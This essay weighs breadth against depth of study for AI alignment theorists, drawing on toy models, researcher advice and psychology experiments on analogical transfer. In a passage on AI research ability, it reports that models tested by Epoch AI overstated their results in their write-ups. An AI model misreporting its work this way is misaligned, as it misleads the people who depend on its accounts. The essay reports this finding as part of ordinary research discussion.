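
Let H be 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and let p be 5%. If returns come early, with r = h/(h + 50), fifty hours of study give an even chance of recognition, and each further hour adds less than the one before. If there is a threshold instead, with r = h²/(h² + 200²), fifty hours give only a 6% chance, and an even chance takes 200 hours.

| Fields | Hours per field | Success with early returns | Success with a threshold |
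|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 400 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 200 | 34% | 22% |
| 40 | 50 | 64% | 11% |

With the same year to spend, a student should study forty fields if returns come early and about ten if there is a threshold. When p is small, the best number of hours per field is close to the one that maximises r(h)/h, the chance of recognition per hour of study. With the threshold, this is 200 hours. With early returns, the first hour in a field is always the most productive, so spreading the year over more fields always improves the odds. Taken literally, this means the student should study 2,000 fields for an hour each, with an 86% chance of success. Nobody can learn to recognise the models of control theory in an hour, so the early-returns curve must be wrong near its start, and every subject presumably has some threshold.

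The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where the threshold lies. If it took 50 hours to reach an even chance of recognition on the threshold curve, forty fields would again be best, with a 64% chance of success. If it took 1,000 hours, two fields would be best, with a 5% chance. The 200-hour threshold favours depth less than it seems to, because 200 hours is about one or two introductory courses, roughly what Wentworth recommends. An advocate of depth has to argue for a much higher threshold to justify real specialisation.

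Luu's essay suggests that the threshold may be higher for some kinds of knowledge. He estimates that a fast reader could get through the texts for most technical degrees in 40 to 100 hours. He says this is enough for some aspects of a problem, but others take thousands of hours of applied work. If it took 2,000 hours in a field to have an even chance of recognizing a match, a lone theorist would do best to study a single field and would have a 2.5% chance of success. Ten people who each mastered a different field would have a combined 22% chance, if all ten understood the problem well enough to notice a match. A high threshold is therefore a better argument for teams of specialists than for a lone specialist.

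Depth is not always better for a team, however. With the threshold back at 200 hours, ten specialists would have a 40% chance of success between them, while ten generalists who each covered ten fields, with no overlap, would have a 92% chance. That result requires a hundred equally promising fields, and it is hard to believe that so many exist.

Some fields look more promising than others, and a sensible student starts with those. Suppose the most promising field has a 20% chance of containing a useful model, and each subsequent field has four-fifths of the previous field's chance.

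| Fields, likeliest first | Success with early returns | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 32% |
| 5 | 47% | 44% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% |
| 40 | 40% | 6% |

The best number of fields is now about eleven with early returns and five or six with the threshold. The student should stop sooner because later fields take hours away from better ones. Wentworth's case for covering very many fields therefore depends heavily on his claim that nobody can say in advance which ones will help, and it weakens if students can rank the fields even roughly.

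The model counts the matches a theorist misses but not the false ones, which waste time and may be more common after light study. It also treats fields as unrelated, although linear algebra makes both control theory and statistics quicker to learn. The model is consistent with Wentworth's claim in *Study Guide* that his reading list is "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds something and nothing depends on finishing the list. That can be true across subjects even if each subject has a threshold within it.

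### The breadth–depth dilemma

Researchers in neuroscience and psychology have studied a related problem, and their standard example is a graduate student choosing courses. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz et al., 2020) describes a student who wants to find the area of research most likely to lead to an important discovery. In the paper's model, each option has an unknown chance of success. The decision-maker must decide in advance how to divide a fixed number of samples among the options, then chooses the option that looks best from the results.

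Suppose each option's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone with up to about five samples should then try as many options as possible, once each. With more samples the best policy changes abruptly, and the number of options worth trying grows only as the square root of the number of samples. Someone with 100 samples and 100 options should try ten options ten times each and ignore the rest. The option that looks best after those trials has about an 87% chance of succeeding again. If they instead try all 100 options once, about half succeed, with nothing to distinguish one success from another, and an option picked from those successes has on average a 67% chance of succeeding again.

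Breadth remains best up to a larger number of samples when good options are rare. In the paper's "poor" environment, the best even split is one sample per option up to about ten samples. In its "rich" environment, where most options are good, the switch to more samples per option comes at three. In the paper's analysis, the decision-maker should also try fewer options if some are known from the start to be better, which agrees with the effect of ranking fields in the model of study time.

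If each sample is a 200-hour course, a student with 2,000 hours has ten samples. When good and bad fields are equally common, the best even split is two courses in each of five fields. When good fields are rare, the best even split is one course in each of ten fields, but only by a small margin. Both plans are broader than a typical doctorate.

The comparison has limits. A student in the model of Moreno-Bote and colleagues uses courses to find the best field and ends up with only that one, whereas a theorist building a library of models keeps everything learned along the way and can use a helpful model from any of the fields. The square-root rule is therefore better advice on choosing a field to master than on how many fields to know.

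Moreno-Bote and colleagues also studied a version with feedback, in which samples come in waves and each wave goes to the options that have done best so far. The best plans start with many options and then narrow, but the square-root rule, fixed in advance, does less than 9% worse. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* considers choices that lead to further choices, as a first course leads to several advanced ones. Following just two branches at each step is usually best in this setting, and a wider search helps mainly when resources are small or good outcomes are rare.

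A student could follow the same pattern by taking introductory courses in a range of subjects and then studying the most promising one in depth. But this depends on each course giving the student reliable evidence about whether its subject will help with alignment, and an exam result only shows whether the student can do the exercises.

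## The arguments against studying other fields first

Breadth and depth are both plans for what to study before starting on alignment. Some researchers think it is a mistake to wait, and would learn each subject only when they need it. Others doubt that any existing subject contains the concepts alignment needs, however well someone learns it.

### Learning on demand

A newcomer once asked on LessWrong whether to build up a base of knowledge first or to start from the alignment problem and work backwards. One researcher who replied had spent about a year retraining for the field, and recommended learning the obvious mathematics (linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms), reading machine-learning papers close to the intended work, and leaving everything else until not knowing it causes trouble. The researcher also advised regularly posing and solving small problems, because that gives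 feedback, and thought Wentworth's reading list demanded too much background before any contact with alignment.

The main argument was that some of the hard steps in conceptual work are philosophical. Suppose a theorist wants an AI agent, such as a cleaning robot, to be conservative, meaning roughly that it avoids drastic or unfamiliar actions. Before writing any equations, the theorist has to define this more precisely. If it means leaving every object where it was, the robot can't move a chair to sweep under it. If it means doing only what human cleaners commonly do, the robot may throw away notes that someone has spread across the floor. A theorist who skips this step may prove theorems about a definition that nobody should use. Courses in economics or dynamical systems might suggest ideas, but they don't teach anyone to choose between such definitions, or to notice if conservatism is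 the wrong thing to ask for.

The researcher also thought that work on the problem narrows what a theorist has to learn. In a preparadigmatic field it might be necessary to learn every subject that could prove useful, but it seemed perverse to do so before looking at the subproblems that other people had already isolated. This is a good answer to Wentworth's claim that nobody can say in advance which fields will help. After a few months of work a theorist may have some idea, and in the model of study time even a rough ranking of fields greatly reduced the number worth studying. But those subproblems reflect the frames of the people who isolated them, and if the frames are wrong, the theorist will narrow the list to the wrong fields.

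*Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), a collection of advice for junior alignment researchers, includes a list of seven traps that newcomers fall into, written with Thomas Larsen the year before. The seventh is spending too long on the underlying mathematics and computer science, whether by taking degrees or by trying to finish a reading list such as Wentworth's. That usually takes several years, while *Leveling Up* estimates that newcomers can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. It still advises them to learn linear algebra, differential calculus, probability and basic machine learning very well, and to learn other things as they come up. It also warns that newcomers can overcorrect for each trap.

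The estimate may well be right, but it doesn't do much to settle whether newcomers should study other fields first. It takes years to reach the frontier of physics because physicists know so much. If a newcomer can reach the frontier of alignment in six months, Wentworth could take that as a reason to look for tools in other fields. One commenter on the list similarly objected that nobody is close to solving alignment, so nobody knows how much it helps to engage with the existing research. The commenter added that the advice might mainly produce people who resemble current researchers and struggle to think beyond their approaches.

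Another commenter replied that two years of preparation would use up most of the time left if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might be two or three years away. Someone who had started Wentworth's five or six years of study when the list appeared would have finished most of it by now. The argument therefore looks overstated in hindsight, though the pace of AI progress since then makes it harder to dismiss for someone starting today.

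Some empirical researchers favor experiments over long preliminary study, even within their own field. In September 2025 a mentor in interpretability told newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before moving to throwaway projects of one to five days each. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* rates reading papers as generally unimportant compared with running experiments, except at the start of a project or in areas with a lot of relevant earlier work. Its rough weights for judging a collaborator are 70% for getting ideas to work quickly and 10% for deciding which research directions are important.

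Experimenters can safely learn on demand because they can discover their mistakes by running experiments. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommends experiments that finish within about sixteen hours, so a researcher who has misunderstood something may find out by the next morning. A theorist who has settled on a bad definition of conservatism may not find out for years. Learning on demand suits theorists best when they have another way to catch mistakes, such as a colleague who is good at finding counterexamples.

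### Tools nobody thinks to look up

Someone who learns on demand has to notice that they lack some piece of knowledge. Wentworth argues in *Study Guide* that a first exposure to a subject at least shows students what there is to look up, even if they forget the rest. *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* adds that study can reveal which problems are tractable. For example, a theorist might design a way of supervising an AI system that requires the supervisor to find the best of an enormous number of combinations. After a course on algorithms, the theorist might recognise the task as NP-complete, a notoriously hard type of problem, and change the design. Without the course, the theorist might spend months looking for a fast method, and the failed attempts would not show which subject to study.

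People who learn a subject for one purpose may also find it harder to recognise where else it applies. Another person who answered the newcomer on LessWrong warned that people who start from a problem can build their understanding of a tool around an unusual example. Someone who learns about feedback only to repair the cleaning robot's sensor may remember it as a theory of faulty sensors and never think of it when looking at a government budget. The commenter suggested learning linear algebra and probability in their own right, and for most other subjects just remembering what each is about, to know when to return to it.

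In practice, Wentworth came closer to learning on demand than his reading list suggests. He says he studied most of the subjects because they were relevant to a problem that interested him at the time, and practised them by applying them to that problem. But he was interested in many problems, most of them outside alignment, so learning on demand led him to study many fields.

The remaining disagreement depends on how likely a theorist is to need a course, how much taking it helps them notice the need, and how much work it would save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course takes 100 hours and has a 5% chance of containing a tool the theorist will need. A theorist who has taken the course has a 60% chance of noticing the need. One who hasn't has a 10% chance, and takes the course only after noticing. If the tool saves V hours of work, studying in advance gains an average of 0.05 × 0.6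 × V − 100 hours, while waiting gains 0.05 × 0.1 × (V − 100). Studying in advance is better only if V is more than about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. If the chance of needing the course is 80%, as might be true of linear algebra, V only has to exceed 230 hours. This may be why nearly everyone in the debate recommends the same few basic courses.

Initial progress on alignment could easily be worth more than two years of one person's time, so an advocate of breadth can accept these figures. The 10% is a bigger concern for the advocate, because if something raised the unprepared theorist's chance of noticing to 50%, advance study would be worthwhile only for tools that saved almost ten years of work.

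AI chatbots have probably made it much easier to find the relevant field after meeting a problem. When Wentworth wrote about the card game Proset in 2021, a player had to think of linear algebra before looking up how to find a nullspace. A player can now describe the cards in plain words and ask a chatbot which branch of mathematics applies. But this works because Proset has exact rules, which alignment theorists usually lack. A theorist also has no reason to ask a chatbot about something that doesn't yet look like a problem.

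### Borrowed concepts and the core of the problem

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more basic objection in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He writes that minds are large and interdependent, with many aspects that people don't yet know how to think about, so researchers have to discuss minds directly, at their own level. He thinks those who keep to tidy empirical or mathematical topics will be looking where it is easy to search rather than where the problem lies. Wentworth criticizes most of the field for the same reason, but Benson-Tilsen's version also counts against Wentworth's own method, because a borrowed mathematical model is usually tidy and was seldom made to describe a mind.

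One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is a researcher who studies a chess-playing program and then decides that it is too simple to reveal much about minds. He wants the researcher to consider a much broader conclusion, that studying anything unlike a mind won't reveal much about minds. By that standard, the cleaning robot would not reveal much either. All three frames treat it as a device that responds to a number, and none explains what it would mean for the robot to want a clean room or to have a concept of dirt. Benson-Tilsen thinks that research has barely addressed questions of this kind, such as what values are.

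His alternative involves little reading beyond some of the less mathematical writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, since "you cannot read the understanding that you need." Most of the work is a game in which one person proposes a design for a safe AGI and another tries to break it. He suggests playing it five or ten times as much as a newcomer otherwise would, and starting with complete designs, because someone who proposes a single component can move the difficulty elsewhere without noticing. For example, having a second AI system check whether the cleaning robot has covered its sensor might seem to help until the breaker asks how anyone would know that the second system was honest. Playing many rounds is supposed to produce new concepts.

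Benson-Tilsen says he is offering advice without evidence. He has worked on the problem for about a decade and says his success as a mentor is unknown. When a reader suggested that he debate someone who works on agent foundations, he said his position was basically a guess about how to do theory. He compared alignment to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology, and most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy and eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He thinks a faster route exists and that nobody knows what it is.

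The comparison supports borrowing more than he seems to intend. People who wanted to reach the moon needed calculus, which they got from mathematicians and astronomers who were not building rockets. Einstein's search for a theory of gravity also counts against rejecting models because they don't resemble the target. A curved surface is not much like a gravitational field, and a physicist who insisted on discussing gravity only at its own level might have ignored Gauss. Benson-Tilsen could answer that Einstein already knew what a theory of gravity had to explain, while alignment theorists lack even that. This is a fair point, and it suggests borrowed models are more useful after somebody has stated the problem well.

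Study can also become a way of avoiding the problem. Johannes C. Mayer described this in a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a funding proposal for a seminar on alignment theory. He had tried to teach people alignment research but could rarely get them to make a serious attempt at the hard parts. They drifted to an easier problem or went off to read and study mathematics. He wrote that linear algebra may be difficult, but at least the path is clear. Carol, the researcher in Wentworth's story who turns away from a hard problem within seconds, could just as easily have picked up one of the textbooks on Wentworth's list.

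Mateusz Bagiński, who organised the seminar, agreed that it is hard to keep people's attention on the problem. He still wanted them to start with existing work, because it shows which lines of thought fail and why. This is a reason to study earlier attempts at alignment, which takes much less reading than studying twenty other fields. Mayer did not blame Wentworth. He said Wentworth was the only person he knew who had thought seriously about how to train alignment researchers and then tried it on any scale.

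AFFINE has since argued that the field's understanding has large gaps that work on the clear problems now available will not fill. Its organisers say that researchers make progress mainly on problems they can describe in language borrowed from another science, and that they keep improving the formal tools they have but are slow to acquire new ones. The organisers blame incentives. Funders and employers reward work they can easily understand, and most training programmes want results within months. A newcomer to an unsettled field can meet that deadline only by accepting someone else's frame early.

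This could happen with the cleaning robot. Control theory covers bad sensors extensively, so an ambitious student can write a paper about the sensor in a summer. No field has a ready-made account of what it is to want a clean room, so the student would probably put that question off. A student who knew more fields would have more papers to choose from, but might be no closer to answering it.

Yams and colleagues' interviews fit this account, since funders preferred proposals on established directions. But the organisers' complaint is about where effort goes, and they don't measure how much work uses models borrowed from other fields. Their view is consistent with borrowed models working well wherever people have used them, and even with one more borrowed model filling part of the gap if somebody had the time to look for it.

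### Finding questions when AI can answer them

AFFINE's organisers expect AI to make this shortage worse. AI is easiest to train on problems with checkable answers, so it should keep improving fastest at research within an existing frame. The organisers conclude that progress will come to depend on people who can find the right question and state it clearly.

AI's recent results in mathematics support the first part of this. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October 2026, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The conjecture dates from 1991, so for 35 years mathematicians had known exactly what would count as an answer.

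Still, a precise question can be very hard, and specialists had not answered this one. The models presumably had to find an approach the specialists had missed. If so, AI can already find new ways of looking at a problem that has an exact statement and a way to check answers. The skill that remains scarce would then be turning a confused worry into an exact statement, which is narrower than "framing".

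AI has done worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A rerun with a second model and different supporting software failed in the same ways. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

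In both tests, people supplied the question and the agents failed to answer it well. The tests therefore show a weakness in the agents' research, but they don't show that finding questions is the main weakness. The companies have since released stronger models.

Anthropic's description of its own work is harder to reconcile with the organisers' view. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 the company said Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which is close to what AFFINE claims. But Anthropic also said that people now made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That sounds as if AI already chooses most of the questions, but the percentage is a poor guide to the importance of those decisions because it counts choosing the next experiment the same as choosing what to mean by alignment.

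If AI takes over most of the execution, broad researchers might benefit more than anyone. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. With such help, a theorist who suspects that a model from biology fits an alignment problem could have a rough test of the idea by the evening. In the model of study time, this would lower the threshold for using a field and so favour studying more fields.

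However, language models also compete with the generalist. They have been trained on far more fields than any person could study, and they may also be better at recognising which known tool fits a problem once somebody has stated it precisely. The generalist's advantage would then be in problems that are still too vague to give to a model.

Somebody also has to judge the results. AFFINE's organisers point out that it is very hard for people to evaluate intellectual work they could not have done themselves, and the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test show why this matters. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true of a real AI system. A theorist who had taken only one economics course might accept a flawless proof that rests on something like Carroll's assumption about severe harm.

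## Whether people recognise a known model in an unfamiliar problem

The argument for breadth holds only if slight knowledge of a model is enough to notice where it applies. Wentworth's example, the card game Proset, isn't evidence for this, because he had studied linear algebra for years before he played it. Psychologists have been testing this since about 1980. They show people the solution to one problem, give them a second problem that the same solution fits, and count how many make the connection without help.

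### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. A strong ray would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only there. Among students who had read no related story, 8% found this answer in one experiment and 10% in another.

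Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but an army would set off the mines, so he splits his army and sends a group down each road at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the small groups to the weak rays.

In the most telling experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the answer. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 (20%) found it. Two of the 3 gave partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person in the group noticed the connection. Forgetting can't explain the difference, since both groups recalled about three-quarters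 of the general's story.

Students did better when they read only the general's story. Of 37 people, 43% solved the problem before getting a hint and 76% had solved it by the end, though two of them had found the answer before they read the story. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that, without a hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't.

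These experiments support Wentworth's claim that recognition is the slow step in borrowing a model, because most people could apply the general's solution once they thought of it. They count against his claim that slight acquaintance is enough for recognition. However, the hint didn't say which story to use or how, so theorists could give themselves the same hint by deliberately running through every model they know. That is much easier with three stories than with several hundred models.

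Gick and Holyoak also saw people make false matches. In one experiment, students suggested their own plans for the general before they tried the tumour problem. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 later proposed spreading the ray treatment over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did. The idea fails because the tumour and the healthy tissue would still receive the same treatment.

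A good match can narrow people's thinking too. Of the students who had no story to draw on, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general's attack. People who already have a good answer may sensibly stop looking for others, but an alignment theorist can't be as sure that a borrowed answer is good.

In a follow-up published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make people notice the connection unprompted. Stating or diagramming the principle behind a single story did little. Reading two analogous stories before the problem worked better. Other experimenters then varied the delay and the setting. After six minutes, people showed weak transfer if the problem came in the same setting as the stories and none if it came in a different one. The delay may be much longer for a theorist, who may need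 a model years after taking the course.

### Why the wrong memories come to mind

People are better at judging analogies than at recalling them. *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* (Kessler, Proske and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by Dedre Gentner and others in 1993. People judge two cases a sound match when they are shown that both have the same underlying structure. But when they search their memories, they mostly recall cases that share surface features, such as the same kinds of objects, places or characters. One proposed explanation is that searching memory by structure takes far more mental work than searching by surface features.

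Kessler and colleagues also summarise the psychologist Laura Novick's account of how transfer can fail. A person may fail to recall the useful case, recall a superficially similar one that misleads them, or recall the right case but not know how to apply it. Wentworth's advice to look up the details later addresses only the last problem.

Surface features help when the old and new problems come from the same field. Beginners in statistics and computer programming often use worked examples as guides to new exercises, according to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989). They add that people transfer a solution unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look unlike each other. This weakens the case for studying many fields, since a theorist who borrows from biology or economics is usually trying to connect problems of that kind.

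Expertise can change what people notice. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how similar their solutions were. The undergraduates tended to group the problems by visible features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while the doctoral students grouped them by principles such as Newton's second law. Two papers that adapted the method for biology, *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* and *Using the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Changes in Conceptual Expertise*, describe the design of the 1981 study.

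Kessler and colleagues cite a second study by Chi's team, in which physics professors sorted 19 of 20 problems by principle, a graduate student sorted 17, an intermediate student 13 and a beginner none. If the intermediate student was typical, people learn much of this skill well before mastery, but one student is very weak evidence. All the problems were from physics, so the results don't show whether a physicist would recognise a physical model in an economy.

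### The same pattern in different fields

Benjamin Rottman, Gentner and Micah Goldwater came closest to testing the assumption behind the argument for breadth. In an early report of the work, *Expertise Effects on Sorting Strategies of Causal Phenomena* (Gentner and Rottman, 2006), participants sorted 25 cards with short descriptions of real phenomena, one for each combination of five causal patterns and five fields.

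Positive feedback, in which a change causes more of itself, is one such pattern. In a bank run, withdrawals weaken the bank, which frightens other customers into withdrawing their money. In a warming ocean, melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Descriptions of the two cases share hardly any vocabulary.

Five cards served as headings, each describing a different causal pattern in a different field, and participants placed the other 20 under them or under "Other". A card about a bank run could go under the economics heading or the positive-feedback heading, and the experimenters didn't say which to prefer. The wording favoured sorting by field, since descriptions from the same field scored an average of 0.21 on a computer measure of relatedness, while those with the same causal pattern scored 0.10.

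Introductory psychology students sorted more cards by field, while students of physics and of an integrated science programme sorted more by causal pattern. Both differences were statistically significant, but only modestly, and each group had about twenty people. Even the science students sometimes sorted by field when two descriptions used very similar language.

Kessler and colleagues report that advanced science students in the fuller 2012 study recognised the patterns outside their own subjects, including in economics, without being asked to look for them. This is the best experimental evidence that breadth helps, but the students were not yet researchers, and an integrated programme would have shown them the same patterns in several sciences.

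But students were not randomly assigned to science degrees. Kessler and colleagues note that unprompted transfer is predicted by scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Strong abstract reasoners may be more likely both to join a demanding science programme and to see the patterns. The same selection effect may also apply to the physicists Wentworth wants to recruit.

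A small study of science students compared single majors, double majors and doctoral students. The students sorted problems, some of which involved emergent processes, in which many separate interactions add up to an overall pattern. Double majors and doctoral students mentioned more features of emergence than single majors did, but they were no more likely to group the emergent processes separately from the others, so their extra knowledge had not clearly improved recognition.

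Training experiments avoid part of the selection problem because the experimenters choose what people learn. In *On the acquisition of abstract knowledge*, Goldwater and Gentner (2015) tested two kinds of lesson. In one, people studied an explanation of how each example worked. They became better at drawing that example's causes and effects, but no better at spotting the pattern in new examples. In the other, people compared examples with the same pattern, which helped them spot it elsewhere. People who did both improved most. An earlier, similar experiment had found that comparison alone helped little, but comparison and explanation together brought beginners close to the level of science experts.

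This result matters for anyone planning to take one course in each of many fields. A course usually explains its examples well and draws them from its own subject, like the lesson that improved understanding without improving recognition. A student could follow every lecture on control theory and still not see a feedback loop in a government budget. Comparing the budget with an example from the course might help the student see the loop, so a second field may be useful both for its own models and for giving the student something to compare with the first.

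Pavlova (2024), in *Building Abstraction*, found a similar benefit from prompting people to compare examples. People who understood the causal system in the first example were more likely to notice the pattern in later ones. So were people who accurately matched the parts of two examples, even after controlling for that understanding.

The review *How does the Human Mind Think and Learn about Feedback Loops?* (Kastens and Shipley, 2023) lists biases that could stop people from getting even the individual causal links in a loop right. For example, people notice two things rising together more readily than one rising as the other falls. Every loop that corrects itself, such as a thermostat's, contains a link of the second kind, so this bias could make the pattern that control theory is meant to teach especially hard to see.

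*Is this feedback loop positive or negative?* (Shipley, Kastens and colleagues, 2025) gives teachers a test on feedback loops. Students sort twelve stories by type of loop and by whether the outcome is desirable, so teachers should quickly be able to spot a student who thinks "positive feedback" means a good result.

### An hour or two of training

Goldwater also worked with Kessler and colleagues on a larger test of training. They recruited 183 German speakers, aged 18 to 35, with the school qualification needed for university. Participants sorted twelve cards under headings with four causal patterns, and counted as pattern sorters if they placed at least nine cards by pattern. Only 4 of the 183 did so before training.

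The experimenters then gave most of the others one or both of two lessons. One lesson explained eight examples from history and electrical engineering, named their patterns, and had people match the parts of a historical case to those of an electrical one. The other was a tutorial on how systems with each pattern behave when someone changes a variable. The whole session took about one to two hours, depending on the training.

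| Training | People | Pattern sorters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and comparison | 45 | 16% |
| Tutorial on behaviour | 46 | 15% |
| Both | 43 | 37% |

These are sizeable gains for so little study. Still, more than 60% of the people who had both lessons did not become pattern sorters, even though they had just learned the four patterns and the only other thing to find in the headings was the four fields. A theorist with a large library of models has many more patterns to choose from and no headings to help.

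Participants next worked with ten simulated systems built from the same patterns. They explored each system and drew a diagram of its causes and effects. Then, after receiving the correct diagram, they tried to steer the system to a target. On average, the trained groups did no better than the untrained group at either task.

The pattern sorters did better than other trained people. On average, they drew the correct diagram for 62% to 73% of the systems, depending on their training, compared with 55% for the whole sample excluding the four initial pattern sorters. The experimenters controlled who got training but not who became a pattern sorter, so patience or ability could explain the difference. People who spent longer on the cards sorted more of them by pattern.

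Recognising the pattern also wasn't enough to control a system. Pattern sorters who had been given only explanation and comparison reached the target in 54% of the systems, about the same as everyone else, while pattern sorters who had taken only the tutorial reached it in 71%. Each group had only seven people, but the result fits the authors' view that people also need to know how a system with that pattern behaves. Wentworth could reply that a researcher would look this up, whereas the participants had the correct diagram in front of them but no textbook and little time.

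Richland and Zhao (2026), in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, distinguish being able to reason about relations from being likely to do it, a distinction that fits both these results and the tumour experiments. They argue that schools should teach students to look for chances to reason this way, as well as how to do it. An exam that names the method to use tests only the ability.

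### Analogies in working groups

Laboratory tasks may poorly reflect how researchers think, so the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at working biology laboratories. In *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, Kretz and Krawczyk (2014) compare his findings with later observations and with their own recordings of a weekly economics reading group.

| Setting | Analogies from outside the field |
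|---|---|
| Biology laboratories | 2% |
| Psychology laboratories and talks | under 25% |
| Engineering design meetings | 45% |
| Economics reading group | 47% |
| Political articles | 77% |

The definition of a field varies between studies. Dunbar counted neighbouring fields as part of the same field, and Kretz and Krawczyk counted finance, statistics and game theory as part of economics. Kretz and Krawczyk found 97 analogies in about seven hours of discussion, and their percentage is based on the 83 whose distance both coders judged the same.

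The biologists used analogies to form hypotheses, design and modify experiments, and explain ideas to one another, and they drew nearly all of them from biology or close to it. The economists, who were discussing other people's papers, usually drew on other fields to create a mental picture and on economics for examples. Writers of political articles were addressing the public. Distant analogies in these settings seem to have served mostly to explain or persuade, so they support breadth less than the percentages suggest.

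Wentworth could fairly object that biologists have a paradigm. On his account, people borrow from distant fields when their own tools have failed, and most laboratory meetings are about problems the field's tools can handle. Engineers designing something new may be a closer comparison, and almost half of their analogies came from outside their field. But counting analogies doesn't show how many of them led to a better design.

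*Explaining the abundance of distant analogies in naturalistic observations of experts* points out that novices also produce distant analogies easily when they choose their own. This ease seems to depend on the speaker's goal and how well the speaker understands the subject under discussion. A teacher who knows how a procedure works can easily think of an everyday comparison for students. Alignment theorists, by contrast, look for an analogy because they don't understand the problem.

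In the reading group, 78% of the analogies had no obvious surface similarity, so people can retrieve cases by their structure, contrary to the impression the tumour experiments give. The group's members were drawing on everything they knew instead of on one story that an experimenter had supplied. But observers can count only the analogies that people made. If someone in the room knew a perfect model and never thought of it, the recording would not show that.

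### Subjects that don't fit one model

A theorist who finds a match may still rely on it too heavily. In *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992) studied advanced learning in subjects where cases vary too much for any ready-made scheme to cover them. Their work with medical students traced many misunderstandings to methods that had served the students well in introductory courses. Simple analogies, a leading example, helped students reach a first understanding but later hindered a fuller one.

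Spiro and colleagues recommend using several analogies for the same concept, so that each can make up for what another leaves out. They compare the way muscle fibres produce force to a rowing crew, the overall movement to a turnbuckle that draws two ends together, and the elastic casing to a woven finger trap. They also want students to work through many cases. In their experiments, students who learned from materials arranged on these principles transferred their knowledge better than students who had the same content in a conventional form.

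Alignment is probably more like such a subject than like Proset. If so, a theorist shouldn't expect to solve a problem by recognising one model that fits and looking up the details. The cleaning robot needed an engineer, an economist and a statistician, because each missed something. This favours breadth, since a theorist needs several models. But the theorist also needs to know each one well enough to tell where it stops applying, and the medical students' difficulties suggest that an introductory course can leave people overconfident about that.

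*Effects of variation and prior knowledge on abstract concept learning* reports that people with less prior knowledge learned a concept better from similar examples, while people with more knowledge learned better from varied ones. Beginners also benefited more from variety if they were first trained to notice the relevant relations. A student who moves between fields too early might therefore learn less than one who first learns the pattern properly in one field and then compares it with others.

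### What one light exposure is worth

Between 20% and 43% of people who had read a single story a few minutes earlier solved the tumour problem without a hint, when about 10% would have solved it without the story. Bauernschmidt found no gain. A course contains far more than a story, so these percentages don't directly estimate the chance that a former student recognises a model, but they suggest that high guesses are optimistic.

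In the calculation about learning on demand, a rarely needed course was worth taking in advance only if its tool saved about 4,000 hours of work, assuming 60% of people who had taken the course would notice when they needed it. If only 40% would notice, the tool would have to save about 6,600 hours. If only 20% would, it would have to save almost 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Whether a course is worth taking in advance therefore depends heavily on how well people learn it, and an hour spent comparing examples across fields could be worth more than an hour spent on another chapter.

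Experiments on students may understate what researchers can do. A student has perhaps ten minutes, little reason to care about an imaginary tumour, and no idea that a memory test might be relevant to it. A researcher can keep a problem in mind for years and meet many possible models in that time. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had already tried and failed to solve a problem spontaneously used a helpful cue they met later. Gick and Holyoak had found no such advantage when they presented the tumour problem before the general's story, so the evidence is mixed. But Christensen and Schunn's result is more encouraging for a theorist who keeps an unsolved problem in mind while studying other things.

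One student in Gick and Holyoak's first experiment said he had thought of an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs, in which several lasers met at the broken filament without damaging the glass. He had also noticed the likeness to the general's story, so the experimenters couldn't tell which had given him the idea.

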